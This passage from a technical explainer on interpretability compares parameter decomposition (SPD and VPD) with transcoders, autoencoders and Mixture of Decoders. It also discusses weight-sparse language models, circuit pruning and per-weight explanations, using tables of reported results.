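| Attention-only network that finds a repeated token | 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| GPT-2 small on two sentences | 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
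| Four-layer language model (VPD) | 2.0 to 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The relative values differ by a factor of 1,600. Some of the difference comes from the choice of p and from the error measure, which is squared error for the toy networks and KL divergence for the language models. The VPD figure also leaves out the frequency penalty, which makes the total penalty about five times as high for a typical subcomponent. Even so, a coefficient that worked on one network is at best a starting point for another.

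### Recognising a bad setting

SPD's test on the network that handles 100 features with 50 neurons is still the clearest record of what a wrong importance coefficient does. Setting the coefficient too low left several input subcomponents important for one feature, while setting it too high led to low importances and high reconstruction losses.

The small layer decomposed by hand earlier shows why importances fall first. For subcomponent A, the average loss was 4(1 − g)²/3 + λg, where g is its importance and λ is the penalty coefficient. This loss is lowest at g = 1 − 3λ/8, so the best importance is 0.96 at λ = 0.1 and 0.63 at λ = 1. Once λ passes 2.7, the best importance is zero and training removes A, even though the layer cannot produce the right output without it. In a full network, subcomponents with small effects disappear before those with large effects. As a quick test, Bushnaq and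 colleagues suggest checking that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs.

The highest coefficients in that test also split the output matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues later attributed this to "a math bug", the negative masks described earlier. SPD's penalty treated any importance below zero as zero, so training could subtract a piece from the output without being penalized. Low importances and poor reconstruction indicate an excessive coefficient more reliably than the number of pieces does.

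A frequency coefficient that is too low is harder to spot. The average number of subcomponents per token can look excellent even if some subcomponents have several unrelated roles, so one has to read examples to notice the problem, preferably with positive and negative inner activations listed separately.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many subcomponents needed on every token | Importance coefficient too low | Raise it |
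| Poor reconstruction, with few importances near 1 | Importance coefficient too high | Lower it |
| Few subcomponents, some with unrelated roles | Frequency coefficient too low | Raise it, and lower the importance coefficient if too little stays active |
| Worse predictions even with every mask at 1 | Weight-difference coefficient too low | Multiply it by ten |
| Nearly all subcomponents still in use at the end | Too few to begin with | Start with more |
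| Good results with random masks, bad ones with a new adversary | Training adversary too weak | Adjust its learning rate or give it more steps |

Another way to choose the coefficients is to add a structure to the language model whose correct decomposition is already known. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix, as they did in the pentagon network, and choosing coefficients that recover it as a single high-rank component. This tests the coefficients on the real model and its data, although an identity matrix is probably easier to recover than most of what the model has learned.

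### Reading the result

At the end of the VPD run, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average token needed 205 of them, or about 8.5 per matrix. This is far below the 768 that a matrix of this size can require, so the decomposition does simplify what happens on a single token. The second layer kept only 848 subcomponents and needed 19 per token, while the last layer kept 3,472 and needed 92.

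Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much of the model's ability these subcomponents capture by removing the leftover matrices and measuring cross-entropy on new text under several kinds of mask. Cross-entropy is a language model's usual prediction loss, and the table also gives it as perplexity. The last column shows what fraction of its pretraining the target network had completed when it reached the same cross-entropy.

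| Masks | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the target network) | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All at 1 | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Random, between the importance and 1 | 2.84 | 17.1 | 26.9% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 11.8% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 19.1 | 11.3% |
| The importance itself | 2.99 | 19.9 | 9.4% |
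| 1 if the importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8.0% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.84 looks small in cross-entropy but large in training compute, because the target network had already reached 2.84 about a quarter of the way through its training. Language models improve quickly at first and then slowly, so the last few hundredths of cross-entropy account for most of the compute. Even the difference of 0.01 with every mask at 1 corresponds to nearly a fifth of the compute. When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they proposed that a decomposition should lose a negligible amount of performance, judged roughly in this way, and the VPD run does not meet that standard once masking begins.

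Together, the subcomponents with zero importance still lower the cross-entropy, even though each one matters very little. The cross-entropy is 2.72 with every subcomponent present and 2.94 with only those whose importance is above zero. Random masks, which leave about half of the unneeded material in place, give a value between the two.

Raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01, which suggests that subcomponents with very small importances contribute little to the computation. Using the importances themselves as masks does slightly more harm, because it also weakens every subcomponent whose importance is between 0 and 1.

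The last four rows are informative only because VPD doesn't train on those masks directly. A decomposition trained on them could easily score better in those rows while explaining less of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the number of active subcomponents and the loss under a newly started adversary as the main results.

Evaluation should use a new adversary because the loss from the training adversary is too low. The training adversary's final loss was 0.57, while a new adversary reached 0.93 in the evaluation at the end of the run. The two are not strictly comparable, since the training adversary acts on only some of the matrices at a time. With random masks, the training and evaluation losses were almost identical, at 0.242 and 0.238, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the gap between the two adversaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues give the adversary more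 steps, they lower its learning rate to keep the number of steps times the learning rate near 2, for example 20 steps at 0.1 or 40 at 0.05.

### SPD on attention and on GPT-2 small

In earlier runs, Christensen and Smith included an easy check in the training loss. Besides random masks, they trained on masks equal to the importances, because the random masks gave a noisy signal and these fixed masks helped training converge.

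Their small test case was the attention-only network that finds a repeated token and copies what followed it. They gave each of its six matrices 100 subcomponents and trained for 100,000 steps. The first layer's attention pattern differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This mismatch didn't show in the reconstruction loss with the importances as masks, which fell to a seemingly near-perfect 0.0001.

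Other evidence suggests that the decomposition found the real mechanism. The subcomponents were active at the expected positions, and the one in the first key matrix appeared to match each token with the position after it. When Christensen and Smith withheld position information from the attending token, its attention to the previous token fell from 1.0 to 0.09. SPD also needed fewer pieces than a simpler method, which splits each matrix by its singular values and discards the pieces that matter least.

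GPT-2 small was much harder because the two sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods left SPD a lot of room to produce a circuit that differed from the model's. A few rank-one pieces in the last layer could write "golf" into the output, leaving every other layer almost empty. Christensen and Smith often saw too many active subcomponents in the last layer and very few elsewhere. To counter this, they gave the losses that mask only some of the layers a coefficient of 10, compared with 0.1 for the other reconstruction losses. The weight-difference loss had a coefficient of one million.

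The 96 active subcomponents are a reduction of about 99% from the whole model, but that figure overstates the simplification. An attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly over the tokens, and the count doesn't include this computation.

Edits to GPT-2 itself provide better evidence because they don't depend on how well the decomposed model scores. In the first MLP, two subcomponents were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Christensen and Smith suppressed the directions given by these subcomponents. For Bryant, the effect was greatest when they removed directions for both his first and last names, perhaps because "Kobe" alone already suggests basketball. Most other facts in a set of 100 were largely unaffected.

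These edits don't show how specific the directions are. Removing a direction that carried much of what the layer does with the name "Bryant" would also lower the probability of "basketball" and leave unrelated facts alone. After the golf edit, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", but that prompt does not contain the name that activates the removed direction. Prompting the model for other facts about the same two people would be a better test.

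Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to a chosen subset of the data, which might take much less compute than decomposing a model for all of its training text. The GPT-2 run suggests that a very small subset makes cheating easier, so some of the saved compute may have to go into stricter masking. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies a different method to larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. The method rewrites each weight matrix as units with only a few connections to what they read and write, and one variant uses only the weights, without any text. VPD's penalties instead limit how many subcomponents each token needs.

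## Comparing weight components with autoencoders and transcoders

An average token in the VPD run needs 205 subcomponents, but this number cannot be compared directly with the L0 of an autoencoder or transcoder because the units are different kinds of object. Any ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on how one counts these units.

### What counts as one unit

Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD with two kinds of transcoder on their four-layer language model. *Per-layer transcoders* are the ordinary kind, one for each MLP layer. A latent in a *cross-layer transcoder* can also write to the outputs of later layers.

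The simplest count is the number of active units per weight matrix or, for transcoders, per encoder. This favors VPD, because VPD needs subcomponents from both matrices in an MLP layer, while one transcoder latent covers the whole step from input to output. A second count therefore includes every active unit that contributes to one MLP output.

The units also differ in size, so a third measure is the total number of parameters in the active units. A per-layer latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector of 768 parameters each, or 1,536 in total, compared with 3,840 for an MLP subcomponent. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840, from one encoder vector and four decoder vectors, while one in the last layer has 1,536.

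The table applies the three counts to an invented case in which VPD uses 10 subcomponents per MLP matrix and each transcoder uses 16 latents per layer.

| Count, averaged over the four layers | VPD | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per matrix or encoder | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Active units behind one MLP output | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| Numbers in the active units | 76,800 | 24,576 | 43,008 |

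VPD looks sparsest per matrix, comes second per MLP output, and uses the most parameters.

All three counts leave out the computation that selects the active units. A transcoder selects its latents using only the layer's input at the current token. VPD's importance predictor uses activations from the whole network and from every position in the text, including later tokens. This extra information may let it select a smaller set, so some of VPD's sparsity could come from the predictor rather than from better units.

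### Accuracy lost at equal sparsity

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. They trained BatchTopK transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, at k = 8, 16, 32 and 64, using the usual transcoder loss, the squared error at each layer's output. VPD lost less accuracy than the transcoders at equal sparsity under all three counts.

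That comparison favours VPD in two ways. VPD trains on the network's final output, which is much closer to what the test measures than the error at each layer. It also trained on 13 billion tokens, while each transcoder trained on 500 million.

To remove the first advantage, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the KL divergence of the final output. They had to choose whether each transcoder would receive the activations as altered by earlier transcoders or the original network's activations. A third option was to replace only one layer at a time. The table shows how much cross-entropy rose when the test used the same arrangement as training and when it used a different one.

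| Method and training arrangement | Same arrangement in the test | Different arrangement in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, altered inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with original inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with altered inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four layers replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

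VPD's lead disappears here. With original inputs, for example, transcoders with k = 16 lose about 0.23, while VPD loses 0.42. But the transcoders do very badly outside the arrangement they were trained in. A rise of 0.18 multiplies perplexity by 1.2, while a rise of 2.9 to 3.5 multiplies it by 18 to 33. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

This is probably because transcoders trained together learn to correct one another's errors. If an earlier transcoder always writes a feature too weakly, a later one can learn to amplify it. But when the later transcoder receives the original activations, it amplifies a feature that was already at full strength. The transcoders can therefore predict text well together even if none of them accurately reproduces its MLP layer.

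Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons for VPD's stability. Its subcomponents are parts of the original weights and pass through the original nonlinear steps. Its training masks a random selection of matrices each time, which covers situations much like all three arrangements. Transcoders could share this second advantage if trained on a random mixture of arrangements, but the comparison includes none trained that way, so it is unclear how much of the stability comes from decomposing weights. It is also unclear why VPD degrades by 0.32 to 0.42 when only the MLPs are replaced, but by only 0.23 when all 24 matrices are masked by the same rule.

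These curves do not include sparse autoencoders, but other work compares autoencoders with transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a network whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's latents matched those vectors with an average cosine similarity 53% higher than an autoencoder's, and its error was 3.8 times lower. *DifFRACT* (2026) found a smaller difference in the image generator FLUX.1, where transcoders matched or modestly beat autoencoders at equal L0 in all six places tested.

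Plain neurons are another baseline missing from the VPD curves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. Without training, this reconstructed the layers' outputs very badly. After the researchers fitted a linear map to correct each pruned output, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, although the activation error was still much larger. The same happened in other models.

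As in the VPD comparison, the training loss probably explains part of this result. The researchers fitted the correction partly to the KL divergence itself, while transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct activations. The method that reconstructs activations best may not be the best at preserving the model's behaviour, so a comparison should report both errors and train every method to minimise the same one.

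### More capacity, or another random seed

Larger transcoders usually have more latents, and it can be hard to tell whether the extra ones represent anything new. Bushnaq and colleagues tested how size affects VPD by starting runs with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as the main run. All four ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, at about the same sparsity and reconstruction. In both kinds of transcoder, however, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

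The capacity test gives a lower live count than the 9,972 reported for the main run, even though the main run is one of the four. The test counts subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens, while the 9,972 figure counts those with an average importance above one in a million. The different thresholds alone cannot explain the gap, because importance never exceeds 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one in a million must be active on more than one token per million. The test may cover only the MLP matrices, or it may ignore very small importances.

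A second check compared units' write directions in small and large dictionaries. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of live latents had more than one close match in the larger one, which is what splitting would produce. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was only 2.7%. However, a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and even between two VPD runs of the same size, the best match for a write direction averages only 0.48. Many subcomponents may have had no match at all, which would keep the figure low whether or not they had split.

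The flat live count is therefore the better evidence. It shows that the number of pieces does not depend on how many the researcher makes available. That number could still depend on the penalty coefficients, as it did in SPD's toy networks.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared how consistent each method was across five random seeds, using the same average of best matches as for groups of subcomponents.

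| Units compared | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |

Untrained VPD subcomponents score about 0.13, so training makes the runs more alike. VPD is slightly more consistent than transcoders trained on the final output, but much less consistent than those trained with the usual loss. The loss at each layer may constrain the latents more, because many sets of hidden activations can lead to nearly the same final output.

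Latents can also be consistent across seeds simply because they copy single neurons, which are the same in every run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained transcoders of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the smallest, which had 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in a run with another seed, and 7,600 of those closely resembled single neurons. A transcoder with 32 times as many latents had only 2.2 times as many with a close match.

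Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much consistency to expect, because a network might have many equally good decompositions. If it does, researchers should be careful about calling any particular subcomponent one of the network's own mechanisms.

### Whether people can understand the units

The main interpretability evidence for VPD comes from *intruder detection*. A language model is given several texts that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. This should be easier if the unit responds to something coherent. In the tests described here, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

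VPD's score depends strongly on the importance cutoff above which a subcomponent counts as active. With a cutoff of zero, many of the examples are texts where the subcomponent hardly matters. Bushnaq and colleagues found that raising the cutoff to 0.1 greatly improved the score and made VPD competitive with transcoders trained on each layer's output. VPD also beat transcoders trained on the final output.

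They justify the cutoff on the grounds that importances below 0.1 contribute little to the model's predictions. That is a good reason to ignore weak importances in this model, but the cutoff needs to be checked again for a new decomposition. Every claim about that decomposition should then use the same cutoff, so that the units counted for sparsity are the ones whose examples people read.

*Weights Read and Write Features* reports a test by a different group, which has its own competing method, *activation-supported parameter decomposition* (ASPD). ASPD learns one set of latents that both reconstruct activations and switch weight components on and off. The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three larger models. They included transcoders by treating each transcoder latent as a rank-one weight component that reads the encoder direction and writes the decoder direction. These components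 do not have to sum to the original matrix. The table gives the share of intruders identified.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On GPT-2 small, the cutoff again makes VPD about as interpretable as a transcoder. On the two larger models, VPD stays close to chance with either cutoff. Its components on Gemma also fire on many of the same tokens (an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD), so many are probably redundant.

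These results count against VPD, but they do not settle whether it can work on larger models. The researchers used the same VPD coefficients for all three models, although the importance coefficient usually needs tuning for each model. They also gave the GPT-2 matrix 24,576 components, eight times as many as the original VPD run used for a matrix of that size, and trained on 2 billion tokens. Automatically adjusting the importance penalty towards a target L0 did not help.

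Part of the difficulty may be that a loss on the final output gives little guidance to a matrix deep inside a large model. With an added loss on the matrix's own output, VPD's scores with the 0.1 cutoff rose to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen but fell to 0.41 on GPT-2.

VPD's other requirements may also lower interpretability scores. Requiring the transcoder's components to add up to the original matrix lowered its score on Qwen from 0.60 to 0.36. Training it instead to withstand random ablations lowered the score to 0.22. The researchers had to adapt the ablation loss to a transcoder's on/off latents, so a better adaptation might lower the score less. Still, someone who only wants units with recognisable activating texts may get better results without these requirements.

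### Editing emoticons by hand

A decomposition of weights should make it easier to change a network deliberately. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ":-(", aiming to make the model complete them all as the surprised face ":o". Replacing the colon token everywhere would not work, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. They chose one and replaced its write direction with the direction that makes the model predict "o", multiplied by an adjustable strength. The subcomponent's inner activation is negative on emoticons, so they also reversed the new direction. For example, with an inner activation of −2 and a strength of 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6 units in the "o" direction. Its read direction stays the same, so it still responds to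 the same inputs.

They compared this with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), a standard way to fine-tune a model by adding a small trainable matrix to a frozen weight matrix. They trained adapters on 10 or 947 examples to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while leaving other predictions unchanged. For each edit, they compared how likely the model became to predict "o" with how much the edit changed its other predictions.

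| Adapter | Side effects on the 20 tokens either side | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Adapter better | Manual edit better |
| 947 examples | Adapter better | Adapter better |

The manual edit therefore has an advantage only when examples are scarce and a decomposition already exists. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues used the chosen subcomponent to select the training examples. A simple text search could have found many of the same emoticon examples, but for a behaviour that is harder to search for, finding examples could be a more valuable use of VPD than manual editing.

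Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed devoted to them, so they call the case cherry-picked. They used the first interpretable edit they tried, and expect that a direction that disturbs the last layer less would work better. The experiment shows that a person can read a subcomponent's role and make a predictable change, but it doesn't show how often this would work.

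*Weights Read and Write Features* tested editing more systematically. For each chosen latent in an autoencoder at the matrix's output, the researchers removed the weight components that seemed to affect it most. They measured what share of the resulting change fell on that latent, then divided this by the share from removing random components. VPD scored 0.5 to 0.9 on the three models, so its edits were no better targeted than random ones. Transcoders scored 2.5 to 4.3 and ASPD 2.7 to 6.7.

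The choice of target probably helped the other two methods, because both learn to rebuild the same output that the autoencoder describes, whereas VPD is trained to preserve the network's final predictions. Even the best edits were not very precise. When ASPD edited a single latent in Qwen, only about 5% of the total change fell on that latent.

### What the extra compute buys

VPD takes far more compute to train than the transcoders in this comparison. A set of four per-layer transcoders with 32,000 latents each has about 200 million weights and was trained on 500 million tokens. VPD's importance predictor has 540 million weights and was trained on 13 billion tokens, so training it alone takes about 70 times as much compute as training all four transcoders. VPD training also requires running the target network with masked weights, which adds more compute.

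With the extra compute, VPD also decomposes the attention layers, which these transcoders don't cover. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most query and key subcomponents in the second layer spread across several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The extra compute may therefore be more worthwhile for someone who needs to study attention than for someone interested only in MLPs.

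The predictor could become a serious obstacle on larger models, because it needs a separate output for every subcomponent. *Weights Read and Write Features* used 442,368 components to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small with ASPD. If VPD used that many and its predictor kept its current width of 2,048, the predictor's final matrix alone would have 906 million weights, compared with 124 million in all of GPT-2 small.

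### Using whole layers as units

In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the loss of accuracy by making each unit more powerful. A transcoder with K active latents can only output combinations of K decoder vectors, which may leave out much of what the original layer does if K is small. Their *Mixture of Decoders* instead activates K *experts*, each a complete linear layer.

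Storing tens of thousands of complete layers would be impossible, so the experts share one decoder matrix D and differ only in how they rescale its outputs:

output = (Σ aₙ cₙ) * (Dᵀz)

Here z contains the values of all the hidden neurons, aₙ is the strength of expert n, and cₙ is its list of scaling factors. The asterisk multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose the shared decoder produces (3, 2), and two experts are active with strengths 1 and 2 and scaling factors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The combined factors are (2, 2.5), so the output is (6, 5).

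If none of its scaling factors is zero, each expert has the same rank as D and can therefore be as expressive as the original layer's output matrix. For GPT-2 small, 21,490 separate decoders would need about 51 billion weights, while the shared design needs 19 million.

Oldfield and colleagues compared Mixture of Decoders with transcoders on four language models of up to 3 billion parameters, giving both methods about the same total number of weights. Mixture of Decoders preserved the models' predictions better at every K they tried, and its accuracy hardly fell as K decreased. Its reconstruction error was up to ten times lower. It also beat *skip transcoders*, which add a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output.

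The experts seemed about as specialised as transcoder latents. Individual experts were competitive at detecting known concepts, such as the topic of a news article. When Oldfield and colleagues strengthened single experts during text generation, language models rated the results about as coherent and clearly themed as those from transcoders.

The comparison looks very different if one counts active parameters. With K = 32 on GPT-2 small, the active latents of a transcoder contain about 49,000 parameters. The active experts add about as many, but they also need the shared encoder and decoder, whose 4.7 million parameters are all active because every hidden neuron is used on every token.

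Mixture of Decoders therefore selects experts sparsely, but the computation each expert performs is not sparse. In the terms used for parameter decomposition, it does well on minimality and badly on simplicity. A researcher can use examples to learn when an expert is active, but explaining what the expert does still requires explaining a full-rank matrix applied to thousands of neurons. Oldfield and colleagues also found that one expert tends to be active on every token and perform a common base transformation, so researchers cannot explain that part of the layer's computation by looking at the texts that activate the expert.

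## Training a network to have sparse weights

The methods described so far analyze networks that have already been trained. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead train language models in which nearly every weight is zero, so that people can read much of the computation directly from the remaining weights. OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes neurons with a few dozen connections each, compared with thousands in an ordinary dense model.

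A latent with sparse activations can still connect to thousands of others, and many of those connections may be *interference weights*, side effects of superposition that serve no purpose. According to a post from the same team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main attraction of sparse weights is that they guarantee that most pairs of units do not interact.

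### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues set a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, much as TopK autoencoders limit the number of active latents. After every training step, they keep the weights in each matrix with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two weights and a step leaves it with 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two become zero. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a later update can make one large enough to be kept.

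The limit on nonzero weights usually tightens steadily over the first half of training, and it also covers biases and the table that turns tokens into vectors. Because the limit doesn't depend on the size of the network, researchers can widen a model without giving it more nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also tried a trainable penalty that approximates L0, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every sparsity level.

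They limit activations more mildly, keeping only the quarter of values with the largest absolute values in most places in the network. Some activation sparsity made the models easier to interpret for a given level of performance, but too much made this trade-off worse.

### Finding the circuit for a task

A sparse model can still have millions of nonzero weights, so Gao and colleagues look for the *circuit* behind one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which a model trained on Python code must choose between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark. Another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow its name.

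A circuit consists of *nodes* and *edges*. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that all the layers share. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues give every node an on/off mask and train the masks to minimise

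task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. After training, the researchers adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to about an 86% probability for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The sparse models' circuits were both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. When Gao and colleagues ablated only a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed, so the model had no other mechanism that could do the task adequately.

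Counting edges can make a sparse model's circuits look simpler than they are, because each node has fewer edges to begin with. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes then had about a third as many weights at 70% and a ninth as many at 90%, but slightly more nodes than before.

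Training with sparse weights seems to make circuits smaller. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small models on simple stories and counted the nodes in their circuits for three tasks. On two of the tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

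### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

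The head scores each earlier token by multiplying that token's key by the current token's query. In this circuit, the query is nearly constant and the key is the "any quotation mark" signal. Suppose the opening mark scores 6 and nine other tokens score 0. The opening mark then receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. If the type signal is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head outputs about 0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

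This circuit uses about a fifth of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

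These three circuits are favourable examples, which Gao and colleagues chose because they seemed simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without the task. In more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

### When pruning finds a circuit the model does not use

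Drori's experiments show that a small, readable circuit can be misleading. In one task, the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the target was "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning assembled a new mechanism out of the model's parts, a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes.

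Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, where matching the first name's gender works as well as choosing the opposite of the second's. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the original model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits used the second name, and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences.

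Part of the problem comes from the normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so these layers amplify whatever is left, and a few nodes can then have the effect of many. When Drori kept the original model's scaling factors, the circuits became much larger but did not always generalise better.

Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. Drori also set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been more faithful. The necessity test gives Gao and colleagues some further protection, since ablating the nonsense circuit could not destroy an ability the model never had. The test protects less against a circuit whose nodes matter in the full model but play a different role there, as Drori found for several nodes.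 A commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommended the remedy used in VPD, where an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on.

### What sparse weights cost

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. More training data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this was still difficult in November 2026.

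The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On the H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse models can't make good use of these units because their nonzero weights are scattered. Better software could recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues argue that no hardware would close the gap completely, because sending each weight to its own place takes extra wiring.

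Limiting only the activations is much more efficient. *Sparse Transformer* describes a five-layer model, trained on children's stories, that uses just 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer on any token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether it would be active on new text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Tightening the limit from 64 active neurons to 8 reduced the sparse model's accuracy by about as much as a 2.3-fold increase in width would restore. However, each neuron still has a full set of connections, so an explanation of when it is active does not explain its weights.

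### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparse training untangles a network, people should be able to explain its individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) tests this on the MLP layers of four models. The researchers set each sampled weight to zero in turn and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions to describe where the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

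Two checks score each function:

- *Recovery* is the share of the lost performance that returns when the weight is restored only where the function says it matters. It should be at least 75%.
- *Inverse* is the share that returns when the weight is restored everywhere else. It should be at most 25%.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at the chosen tokens leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 90%. If restoring it only at the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.0009, inverse is 10%, and the function passes both checks. A function that chose every token would also pass, so the researchers reject any function that chooses more than half of the tokens.

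The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing function. The last column counts a weight only if its average score stays reliably high on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
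| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which does not match these figures.) Nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models disappear on the new samples. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, since they share an architecture and training data. The sparse one has over six times as many explainable weights.

Some of that difference may arise because few weights in dense models have a large effect on their own, and barely measurable effects are hard to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

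Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable explanation. The true share of understandable weights could be higher, because the Python functions test only for particular tokens near the current one and cannot express something like "this name refers to a person". A passing function shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. Still, the explanations can add detail that a neuron's activations do not show. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers in general, but several of its nine input weights respond to numbers with a particular digit count.

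### Bridges to a dense model

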